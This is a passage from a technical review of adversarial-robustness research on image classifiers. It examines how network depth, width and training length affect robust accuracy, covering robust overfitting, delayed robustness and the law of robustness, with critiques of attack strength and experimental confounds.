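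The most robust of the 125 networks had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It had half the parameters of the standard WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th, but needed slightly more computation because it had 17 blocks instead of 15. Some of its lead is probably luck, since it was the best of so many networks, but all of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

Changing one stage at a time led to the same conclusion. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, while removing them from the third raised it. Narrowing the third stage also helped, down to a width factor of 4, but deleting it altogether lowered robustness by two points compared with the standard network.

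The best width setting, with factors of 10, 10 and 4, had 17 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 55.0%, compared with about 52% for the standard network. Halving all three widths gave 54.1% and doubling them gave 55.4%, so widening the network in these proportions helped less and less. Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of their best depth and width settings, and none beat narrowing the last stage alone.

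The doubled version, WRN-34-R, has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12. After ordinary adversarial training, it beat WRN-34-12 by 2.3 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it led by 1.6 points under both attacks. The 125-network grid used PGD alone, so the size of its differences is less certain than their direction.

Matching parameters also favoured the new shape. Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper by a separate team, retrained both networks with TRADES and counted the arithmetic each one needs per image. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

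| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80% |

WRN-34-R was 1.3 points more robust than WRN-34-12 but needed twice the computation, because its first two stages are so wide. It was only 0.6 points more robust than WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation. It still beat WRN-70-16, which has four times as many parameters and needs twice the computation. Making a network deeper and wider in the standard proportions, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, added 1.1 points but took more than seven times the computation.

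A small last stage also helped on ImageNet. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) rearranged the blocks of ResNet-50, whose four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The best arrangement that kept the parameter count at about 26 million had 5, 8, 13 and 1. It raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 30.4% to 33.3%. This comparison also fixed parameters but not computation, and the new network has 27 blocks instead of 16.

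### Why would a smaller last stage help?

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the effect through the Lipschitz constant, in this case of the network's output and not of its loss. For a fully connected network with n layers and independent random Gaussian weights, they prove that the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. Making every layer four times as wide doubles each factor, and adding a layer adds another factor to the product. They conclude that extra capacity has a price. A larger network can fit adversarial examples better, but its output may also change more when an attacker changes the input, and trimming the last stage is a good compromise.

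The theorem only weakly supports this. It holds σ fixed as the layers widen, but common initialization schemes shrink σ in proportion to 1/√h, which cancels the width out of each factor and leaves only the growth with depth. Training then changes the weights, so they may no longer be independent or Gaussian. The bound also gives no reason to narrow the last stage rather than another, since narrowing any stage by the same proportion lowers the product by about the same factor.

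Their measurements of how much each network's output changed under PGD, relative to the change in the input, are more informative. Shrinking the last stage made the output less sensitive and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the second stage also reduced the network's sensitivity, but improved neither stability nor robust accuracy. Narrowing the first stage did not reduce the sensitivity of the whole network.

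The result for the second stage is evidence that sensitivity isn't the full explanation. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the network's outputs, as Wu and colleagues' gradients did. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, and that the early stages need their capacity to fit adversarial examples. Both ideas fit their results, but the experiments don't test either one separately.

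### Total depth and the 7:3 rule

Huang, Lu and colleagues ran two much larger grids on CIFAR-10. In one, each stage had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gave 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. In the other, each stage had one of eight width factors from 4 to 20, which gave 512 networks. They trained the networks with TRADES for 100 epochs and attacked them with 40 gradient steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss.

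Their plots give a Kendall's τ with robustness of 0.561 for depth and 0.220 for width, which doesn't fit their description of "no substantial correlations". If few pairs tied, the deeper of two networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider of two about 61% of the time. Each grid had hundreds of networks, so neither figure is plausibly due to chance. In these grids, total depth predicted robustness fairly well and total width predicted it weakly.

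Adding blocks or channels doesn't automatically help, because networks that needed the same amount of computation still differed considerably in robustness. For example, two networks could both have 15 blocks and a width factor of 10, but one has 11, 2 and 2 blocks in its three stages and the other has 2, 2 and 11. Both have 34 layers and need about the same amount of computation, but the first has about 21 million parameters and the second about 83 million. A plot of robustness against total depth would show them at the same depth, although the first is close to the shape that did well in these experiments and the second is close to the shape that did badly.

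At each total depth, the most robust networks had similar numbers of blocks in the first two stages and fewer in the third. The least robust had most of their blocks in the third. Among the top networks, the average ratio across the three stages was 2 : 2 : 1 for blocks and 2 : 2.5 : 1 for width factors.

Huang, Lu and colleagues then fixed these ratios and asked how to divide a given amount of computation between depth and width. In the depth grid, an extra block adds computation, but under a fixed budget the network has to become narrower to offset it. So depth could be only loosely related to robustness across the grid and still be the better use of a limited budget.

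Depth has an advantage here because it is cheap. If stage i has D_i blocks and a width factor of W_i, the arithmetic is roughly proportional to

$$D_1W_1^2+D_2W_2^2+D_3W_3^2.$$

Only the width factors are squared, so a deeper network can have a lower total if it is narrower. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks with a width factor of 10, for a total of 12 × 10² = 1,200. A network with 35 blocks, split into groups of 14, 14 and 7 with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, has a total of 1,099.

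That second network is WRN-A1, the smallest one built by their rule. They measured the balance by adding up the blocks and the width factors across the three stages:

$$r_D=\frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i+\sum W_i}.$$

"Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness" varied r_D, the number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and widening factors across all stages, from 0.3 to almost 0.95 at budgets of 5 and 20 billion operations. Robust accuracy rose until r_D was about 0.7 and then fell quickly, which led to the paper's 7:3 rule for depth to width. WRN-28-10 has an r_D of 0.29 and WRN-70-16 has 0.41, so by this standard the usual wide residual networks are much too wide for their depth.

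According to the longer 2022 version of the paper, WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16 while using an eighth of the arithmetic. This comparison is a better test of the rule than the paper's headline results, which come from networks that also use a new kind of block. The paper estimates that better scaling alone adds about 2.5 points under AutoAttack, the new block alone adds about 3, and the two together add somewhat over 3.5.

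The ratio's value is partly arbitrary, because it compares the number of blocks with a sum of width factors, which are multiples of an arbitrary base of 16 channels. With a base of 32 channels, the same network would have width factors half as large and a different ratio. The sweep also used TRADES at λ = 6 for every shape, so regularization may again explain part of the advantage of narrow networks.

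### When more depth stops helping

The drop beyond 7:3 shows that a network can be too deep for its budget. Peng and colleagues also found a depth limit on ImageNet, but a specific feature of the training method causes it.

To test more than 150 networks, they used a fast form of adversarial training that creates each adversarial example in one gradient step and lasts only 15 epochs. With the parameter count held at about 26 million, making the network deeper and narrower improved robust accuracy until catastrophic overfitting set in. In this sudden failure, the network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. The training loss drops and training accuracy jumps, so the run seems to be going well.

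A single step finds the worst allowed change only if the loss is close to linear within ε of the image. A network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so that the single step lands somewhere harmless while damaging changes remain nearby. PGD can still find those changes because it takes several steps. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step examples seem to have failed in this second way. Robust overfitting, in contrast, is usually a gradual decline in robustness on test images, and it also occurs when the training attack takes many steps.

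Peng and colleagues thought their two best networks showed an early sign of instability. The deeper one was 0.10 points more robust at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, but 0.49 points less robust at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting is specific to single-step training, so the depth at which it began is not a general limit, and a network of the same shape might train normally on PGD examples.

Their results for larger networks suggest a milder limit, without a collapse. After other improvements, their 26-million-parameter network reached 39.9% robust accuracy. When they enlarged it to about 46 million parameters, adding depth gave 42.1% and adding width gave 41.4%. From there to about 104 million, adding width gave 43.8%, while two deeper, narrower networks reached 43.1% and 42.9%. The best use of extra parameters therefore changed from depth to width as the network grew, although the differences are under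 one percentage point.

Much of the improvement in the smaller network also came from changes other than depth. Of the 9.5 points gained between ResNet-50 and the improved version, rearranging the blocks contributed 2.9, and replacing the activation function (the nonlinear step applied after a layer) contributed another 2.9.

### What else changes with depth

A very deep network can have low robust accuracy because it is hard to train, even if it could represent a robust classifier. Signals and gradients pass through more layers, and the best learning rate often changes with depth. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, the effect of depth also depends on how the weights are initialized. Huang, Lu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all their shapes, so the fall beyond 7:3 may be partly because the deep, narrow networks needed different training settings.

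Robust accuracy on the training images would help separate these explanations. If it falls along with test robust accuracy as a network gets deeper, the network is failing to fit its adversarial examples, but if it keeps rising while test robust accuracy falls, the problem is generalization. Retuning the learning rate at each depth would then show whether a failure to fit comes from the training recipe or from the narrow layers.

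Normalization is another confounder. Most of these networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance, taken from the current batch of images during training and from stored averages during testing. Xie and Yuille found that under adversarial training the batch and stored variances still disagreed in some channels near the end of training. Switching to the stored averages for the last ten epochs raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, a larger gain than the 2.4 points from going to 338 layers.

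They used this fix at every depth, so it can't explain their trend. But each extra block adds normalization layers, so in a sweep without the fix, the mismatch could harm deep networks more than shallow ones. Peng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in ResNet-50. Removing the first normalization layer from each block added 1.2 points, and switching to a method that normalizes each image separately left the network with only 8.5% robust accuracy.

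Training every depth for the same number of epochs also gives deeper networks more computation, which could instead be used for more attack steps during training. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, ResNet-338, with 2.2 times as many layers as ResNet-152, gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Training ResNet-152 with 30 attack steps instead of 10 produced the same gain, from 36.8% to 39.2%, and took about 2.8 times as much computation.

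## Does training longer make networks more or less robust?

Training longer usually makes an adversarially trained network less robust. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls by several percentage points. The evidence on standard training is mixed. Some researchers report that robustness appears late, after tens of thousands of steps, while others find that it declines with more epochs. The reported gains are weaker evidence than the declines, because longer training can also make attacks fail without making the network more robust.

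### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a WRN-28-10 and tracked its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD during training. They trained it for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% soon after the first cut, then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs.

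Meanwhile, the loss on adversarial training images kept falling, and clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%. Anyone watching only those two figures would think the run was going well. This pattern is called robust overfitting, and unlike catastrophic overfitting, it doesn't show up under attacks on the training images.

The same thing happened on four image datasets under ℓ∞ attacks. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the highest robust accuracy on test images, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

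| Images | ε | Robust accuracy, best → last | Clean accuracy, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

The ImageNet result is hard to compare with the others because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, its robust accuracy fluctuated by about nine points near the end, and its clean accuracy collapsed as well. Under ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy fell less on the other three datasets, by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

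Choosing the best checkpoint by its test results can slightly overstate its performance, because some checkpoints score well by luck. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. It scored 53.1% on the test images, against 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images, so luck explains little of the peak.

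Attack failure is also an unlikely explanation. Longer training tends to enlarge a network's outputs, which weakens PGD, so a failing attack would normally make the later checkpoints look more robust.

### Training length and the learning rate

A later checkpoint has had both more training steps and more steps at a low learning rate. Rice and colleagues partly separated the two effects in a ResNet-18. When they moved the first learning-rate cut from epoch 60 to epoch 100, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.6% to 53.3%, with small ups and downs in between. Forty more epochs at the high rate therefore didn't lower the best robust accuracy, and the decline came after the cut. On SVHN, where they started at a rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before any cut. Overfitting seems to begin once the learning rate is low enough, whatever the epoch.

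They also tried lowering the learning rate gradually, for example linearly, along a cosine curve, or in small steps over 500 epochs. This made the robust accuracy curve smoother but didn't prevent the decline, and no gradual schedule produced a best checkpoint as good as the one from the abrupt cut.

A fairer test of training length would give each run its own complete learning-rate schedule, instead of comparing early and late checkpoints from one run. Two experiments by Rice and colleagues nearly do this. With a schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls, extending the run to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final robust accuracy. With single-step adversarial training, a complete 50-epoch run on the same kind of schedule ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about level with the 46.3% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with abrupt learning-rate cuts. The short run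 showed no robust overfitting. Too few epochs gave a worse network and too many brought the overfitting back, so there is a best training length, and it depends on the schedule.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes a sweep

TRADES once looked much better than ordinary adversarial training, largely because of when each run stopped. The published TRADES code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut, so it effectively used early stopping. Under Rice and colleagues' attack, the best TRADES checkpoint of a WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 55.0%. That is 6.4 points above ordinary adversarial training at the end of its run, but 1.8 points below its best checkpoint.

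The apparent benefit of width also depends on which checkpoint is tested. Doubling the width from WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint (56.8% to 58.2%) and by 2.6 points at the end of training (48.6% to 51.2%). Among narrower networks, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint kept improving as width grew, but at the end of training it rose, fell, and then rose again from a width factor of about 5. Someone who tested only finished networks from the middle of that range could conclude that width reduces robustness.

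Training networks of different sizes on the same schedule can also favour one size. On the 100-epoch schedule from the TRADES paper, a wide residual network became less robust by the end of training, but a ResNet-18 did not. When Rice and colleagues used the 200-epoch schedule, both networks declined. Comparing the finished networks from the shorter schedule would therefore put the wide one at a disadvantage, because only it had started to overfit.

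Robust overfitting occurred at every width tested. Longer training and a larger network both help a model fit its training data, but training longer after the learning-rate cut lowered test robust accuracy, while using a larger network generally raised it. Treating both as added "capacity" would therefore lead to the wrong prediction for one of them.

Gowal and colleagues kept each network's best validation checkpoint, so the gains from width and depth in their grid mostly don't reflect differences in robust overfitting. Someone who keeps the last checkpoint instead may see different gains.

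### Long runs that did little or no harm

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including larger weight penalties, blanking out a patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. At mild settings, robustness still declined as training continued, and at strong settings the network no longer fitted the data well. Training to the end with any of these remedies worked no better than stopping early.

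Adding 500,000 images, labelled automatically by an ordinary classifier, largely removed the steady decline. But robust accuracy then varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch, even after training had converged. The last five epochs averaged 52.9%, and the best epoch reached 59.8%. In a sweep with this recipe, testing only the last epoch would give very noisy results, and reporting the best epoch on the test set would overstate robustness.

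Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, had more success by changing the weight penalty during training. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero with a fixed strength λ. In their WRN-28-10, a small λ allowed robust overfitting and a large one kept the network from fitting its adversarial examples. Even the best fixed value from their search left some overfitting. Their method recalculates λ at every step t:

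$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\lVert \nabla_w L\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Here w stands for the weights, L for the adversarial loss and c for a constant chosen in advance. The formula keeps the part of each update that shrinks the weights towards zero in a fixed proportion to the part that comes from the loss. With a good value of c, robust accuracy on validation images no longer declined over a 200-epoch run.

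The adaptive version reached 50.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 45.2% for the best fixed λ, and 87.1% clean accuracy, against 84.3%. However, Ghiasi and colleagues measured both networks at their best validation checkpoints, so the 4.8-point gain doesn't measure how much overfitting the method prevented. Their baseline was also fairly weak, since Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% with the same architecture, ordinary weight decay and similarly strong attacks. The adaptive method seems to make long training runs safe, but these figures don't show that they are better than well-chosen short ones.

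Much longer training also works with some methods. In *AdvFunMatch*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". For each training image, they find a point within about ε where the two networks disagree most, then train the student to match the teacher both there and on the clean image. Unlike an ordinary label, the target changes with the image. They say the earlier, non-adversarial form of this method avoids overfitting over many epochs.

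Their CIFAR-10 teacher was a WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs, twelve times as long as Rice and colleagues' runs. It had 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 student reached 58.3% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the same network under ordinary adversarial training.

Neither figure isolates training length, because the teacher was also trained on 20 million generated images. If an "epoch" there means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the whole run used 120 million images, enough to show each generated image about six times. In an ordinary 200-epoch run, the network sees every photograph 200 times. The harm may come more from repeating the same images than from the number of steps, which would also fit the milder decline Rice and colleagues saw with extra images.

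### Delayed robustness under standard training

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported a similar jump in robust accuracy, which they named delayed robustness. They trained networks on unmodified data and attacked the test examples with PGD throughout training.

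Their models included fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), and a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare. They removed batch normalization from the ResNets and used the Adam optimizer, usually without weight decay.

The ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to rise after about 10,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues describe it as almost equal to clean accuracy by 200,000 steps. A four-layer MNIST network of width 200 also began to improve at around 10,000 steps. That network was trained on only 1,000 different images in batches of 200, so 10,000 steps is 2,000 epochs.

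They explain the rise by how a network divides up its input space. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is linear within each of many small regions. Its formula changes wherever a unit switches on or off. Humayun and colleagues estimate how many of these switching boundaries lie close to an image:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
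2. Move a distance r from the image both ways along each direction, which gives 50 nearby points. For most networks r is 0.005.
3. Pass all 50 points through the network.
4. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others.
5. Add up the counts.

Humayun and colleagues call the result local complexity. In many of the networks, it fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. They call this region migration and report that it always began before the late rise in robust accuracy.

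Large linear regions are not enough to make a network robust, though. A linear classifier has no switching boundaries, so its local complexity is zero, yet small changes to each pixel can make it misclassify an image. Local complexity is also measured over a much smaller area than the attack covers. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every pixel value by 0.03 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than 300 times r. Region migration is a real change in the network that doesn't depend on PGD, but it doesn't measure how robust the network has become.

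### What brought the effect forward

Humayun and colleagues also listed how changes in the set-up affected delayed robustness:

| Change | Network and data | Effect on delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Language model, Shakespeare | Earlier |
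| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| The same increase, with random labels | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalization added | ResNet-18 and convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

These results concern timing, not the final level of robustness. In a sweep with a fixed number of training steps, a wide network could look more robust than a narrow one only because it reached the same stage sooner.

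The evidence for the size effects is also indirect. For the MNIST networks, it consists of plots of local complexity, and the paper cites no plot for the width of the ResNet-18 or the depth of the language model. The entry for weight decay is too simple, since Humayun and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that weight decay can delay or hasten region migration, depending on the amount.

Whether the effect appears earlier with larger batches can depend on whether training length is measured in steps or epochs. A network trained with batches of 512 sees eight times as many images per step as one trained with batches of 64, so if the effect appeared after half as many steps, it would still take four times as many epochs.

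### Were the networks really robust?

The PGD attack on images took ten steps of 0.0156, or 100 steps on MNIST, with ε ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. Ten steps can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so without a random start the attack could not reach the limit at ε = 0.16 or 0.20. Humayun and colleagues don't mention random starts, and even with them ten steps could not cross the full range from −ε to +ε when ε was 0.10 or more. The 100 steps used on MNIST are enough.

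Using too few attack steps would make robust accuracy too high throughout training, but would not by itself make it rise. To explain a rise, the attack must also become less effective as training goes on. Growing outputs could have this effect, and the training conditions favoured such growth. Most of the networks had no weight decay, and without normalization, increases in each layer's weights multiply together. In a plain seven-layer network, making all the weights 10% larger almost doubles the outputs, ignoring bias terms.

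The size of the reported gain is another reason to doubt it. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so if it nearly equals clean accuracy at any tested value, it must do so at the smallest, 0.03 (about 8/255). At that ε, the 2,400-epoch teacher of Wu, Zhou and colleagues still had a 25-point gap between clean and robust accuracy, despite adversarial training on millions of extra images. For the reported gain to be real, standard training would have to nearly close a gap that remains under one of the strongest recipes described here.

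Both explanations predict that delayed robustness disappears with batch normalization, so the effect of batch normalization doesn't show which is right. Humayun and colleagues argue that it keeps switching boundaries close to the training data, which would prevent region migration. It also cancels most growth in the weights of earlier layers, which would slow the growth of the outputs and keep PGD working. Most of the sweeps in earlier sections used networks with batch normalization, so delayed robustness probably played little part in them.

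Humayun and colleagues include one AutoAttack plot in an appendix and say that robustness to AutoAttack also increased. This is better evidence than PGD alone, because two of AutoAttack's components don't depend on the scale of the outputs. But the caption doesn't specify the network or ε, so the plot can't support the larger claims about CIFAR-10.

### AutoAttack at a much smaller ε

A later study, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), provides a stronger test, using AutoAttack throughout with ten steps and five restarts for its gradient-based parts. Robust accuracy rose late in training, along with region migration, in a fully connected network with skip connections on MNIST, a ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The transformers, which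 process an image as a sequence of patches, showed the effect even though they used layer normalization rather than batch normalization.

This makes it unlikely that delayed robustness is entirely an artefact, but the evidence supports only a small effect. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the study used an ε of 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and about a twelfth of the smallest ε in the 2024 experiments. On MNIST it used 0.03, a tenth of the usual value. The study therefore can't confirm the earlier claims about ε values from 0.03 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

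Fahradyan and colleagues trace region migration to massive activations, a handful of values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest. A unit with weights w and constant b switches at a distance from its input x of

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no constant term is 0.04 from its switching point at the input (1, −0.7), so a small change could switch it. If the first value grows to 100, the distance grows to 59.4. One huge value can therefore keep most units far from their switching points, and skip connections carry it from layer to layer. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, for a network of this kind, a large enough value keeps every unit from switching anywhere within a given distance of the input. The network is then linear in that region, but not necessarily robust.

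The researchers tested the link by setting the largest activations to zero in trained networks. In the smaller vision transformer, removing the top four raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and cut the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged from 39.8% to 21.9%. Removing four random activations changed almost nothing. But removing the top four also lowered clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, and a damaged network is probably easier to attack for many reasons. Even before any removal, the attack changed about 60% of the predictions, so if the researchers used the same ε of 0.0025 here, this network was still very fragile after its late gain in robustness.

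### Delayed robustness in a linear model

In *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found delayed robustness in a model with no hidden layers. The case is useful because a linear model's true robustness is easy to calculate.

They trained a two-class linear model on points that a boundary through the origin separates perfectly. An earlier theorem by Soudry and colleagues describes how the weights then change over t steps of gradient descent:

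$$w(t)=\hat{w}\log t+\rho(t).$$

The vector ŵ gives the direction of the largest-margin separator, the boundary whose nearest training point is as far away as possible in ℓ2 distance. The log t term grows slowly because each correctly classified point contributes a gradient that shrinks exponentially with its margin. Doubling this term means going from t steps to t², for example from a thousand to a million. The remainder ρ stays bounded, so it matters less as the log t term grows, and the boundary slowly turns toward its final direction.

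Das and colleagues worked out what happens to the bias, the constant b that shifts the boundary away from the origin. Late in training, only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still matter:

$$\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{1}{t}\big(A_+e^{-b}-A_-e^{b}\big).$$

A₊ and A₋ measure the total influence of the support vectors in the two classes. The two terms balance at b = ½ log(A₊/A₋), so if one class has four times the influence of the other, the bias drifts towards 0.69. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b| divided by the length of w. With balanced classes, this distance stays small at first, grows as the bias drifts, and later shrinks because the weights keep growing while the bias settles. (The derivation assumes that the weights have already reached their final direction.)

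This movement had no visible late effect on ordinary test points, but accuracy on test points within 0.01 of the true boundary took millions of steps to reach its maximum. When Das and colleagues attacked ordinary test points with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 1, accuracy again showed a delayed rise, in both 2 and 1,024 dimensions. The delayed rise also appeared in models without a trainable bias, so the late drift of the bias can't be the only cause.

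In 1,024 dimensions, the rise can't reflect real robustness. The inputs are uniform between −5 and 5, and the true boundary gives every coordinate equal weight. Changing every coordinate by 1 can move a point 32 units towards that boundary, or about 30 after clipping to the data range. The points' distances from the boundary have a standard deviation of only 2.9, so an attacker can move practically every point across it, and true robust accuracy is close to zero however long training lasts. In two dimensions, the true boundary has a robust accuracy of 64%, and shifting it by a few hundredths of a unit barely changes that.

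Growing weights could easily have disabled PGD here. Once w has length 36, a point 2.9 from the decision boundary has a margin of about 104. At that margin, the loss gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and PGD stops moving the point.

Das and colleagues concluded that delayed robustness doesn't require depth. Their theory shows that a linear boundary can keep moving long after training accuracy levels off, but their result in 1,024 dimensions is better evidence for another conclusion, that PGD can show delayed robustness in a model that isn't robust at all.

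### Experiments in which more epochs reduced robustness

In other experiments with standard training, robustness declined as training continued. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) studied graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. They trained two-layer networks to sort scientific papers by topic, using the citations between them. The attacker could add or delete links, up to a limit that ranged from 10% to 40% of the total, which is quite different from making small changes to pixels.

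The researchers measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack after every epoch, and repeated each experiment ten times. On both citation datasets, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose as the network learned the task and then fell. Stopping before the end of training therefore gave the most robust networks. The same happens in robust overfitting, but these networks had never trained on adversarial examples.

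Ennadir and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far an attack of size ε can change the output of a T-layer network after t epochs:

$$\gamma=\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^{t}\big\lVert W_0^{(i)}\big\rVert+2^{t+1}\big\lVert W_*^{(i)}\big\rVert\Big).$$

W₀ contains a layer's starting weights, and W∗ contains the weights that training converges towards. For two layers, the bound quadruples with every epoch, growing by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ after 100 epochs. The paper interprets this growth as a sign that longer training increases vulnerability, but a looser upper bound doesn't mean that the true change is larger. Under a stronger assumption about the shape of the loss, the paper's own bound shrinks with more epochs. The measured decline is therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

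In *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, Thomas Walker found that in small experiments on artificial 3 × 3 images in three classes, robustness tended to fall as training continued for up to 192 epochs. Walker used PGD to find how much each test image had to change before the network classified it differently. The main network had three hidden layers of 16 units, and robustness fell more in a smaller network. On MNIST, robustness fell under standard training but stayed fairly constant under adversarial training.

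Walker also found that networks trained with larger batches were less robust during the first few epochs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger batches make delayed robustness appear earlier, because Walker compared networks by epoch, and those trained with larger batches had made fewer updates by the same epoch.

These declines come from small models, and Walker's plots don't show how much the results vary between seeds. Still, growing outputs can't easily explain the declines, because larger outputs would make PGD miss more adversarial examples and so raise measured robustness. Robustness might also recover with longer training. Walker used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and both sets of runs may have ended before the stage at which Humayun and colleagues and Fahradyan and colleagues saw robust accuracy rise.

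## What does theory predict for width, depth and training?

Theory gives good reason to expect small networks that fit noisy data closely to be fragile, but it doesn't guarantee that large ones will be robust. Its predictions for depth and training length depend on the data, the activation function and the starting weights.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the maximum rate at which its output changes with its input. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a function with too few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy data closely.

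Their theorem concerns n training examples with d input dimensions and labels y between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, and σ² is the average variance that remains once the input is known. A function whose mean squared error on the training data is below σ² has therefore fitted some of the noise. If a function with p parameters gets below σ² by a margin η, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

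where ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The result holds for every function in the class at once, whatever training method produced it.

The theorem assumes that the noise isn't zero, since a simple smooth function might otherwise fit the data perfectly. It also assumes that the parameters are of limited size and that small changes to them have small effects on the output. The last assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. For some constant c, every bounded function must satisfy

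$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}\Big).$$

A smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. With d = 784 and both constants equal to 1, at most 4% of inputs can have outputs more than 0.1 from the average, and fewer than one in a million can have outputs more than 0.2 from it. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

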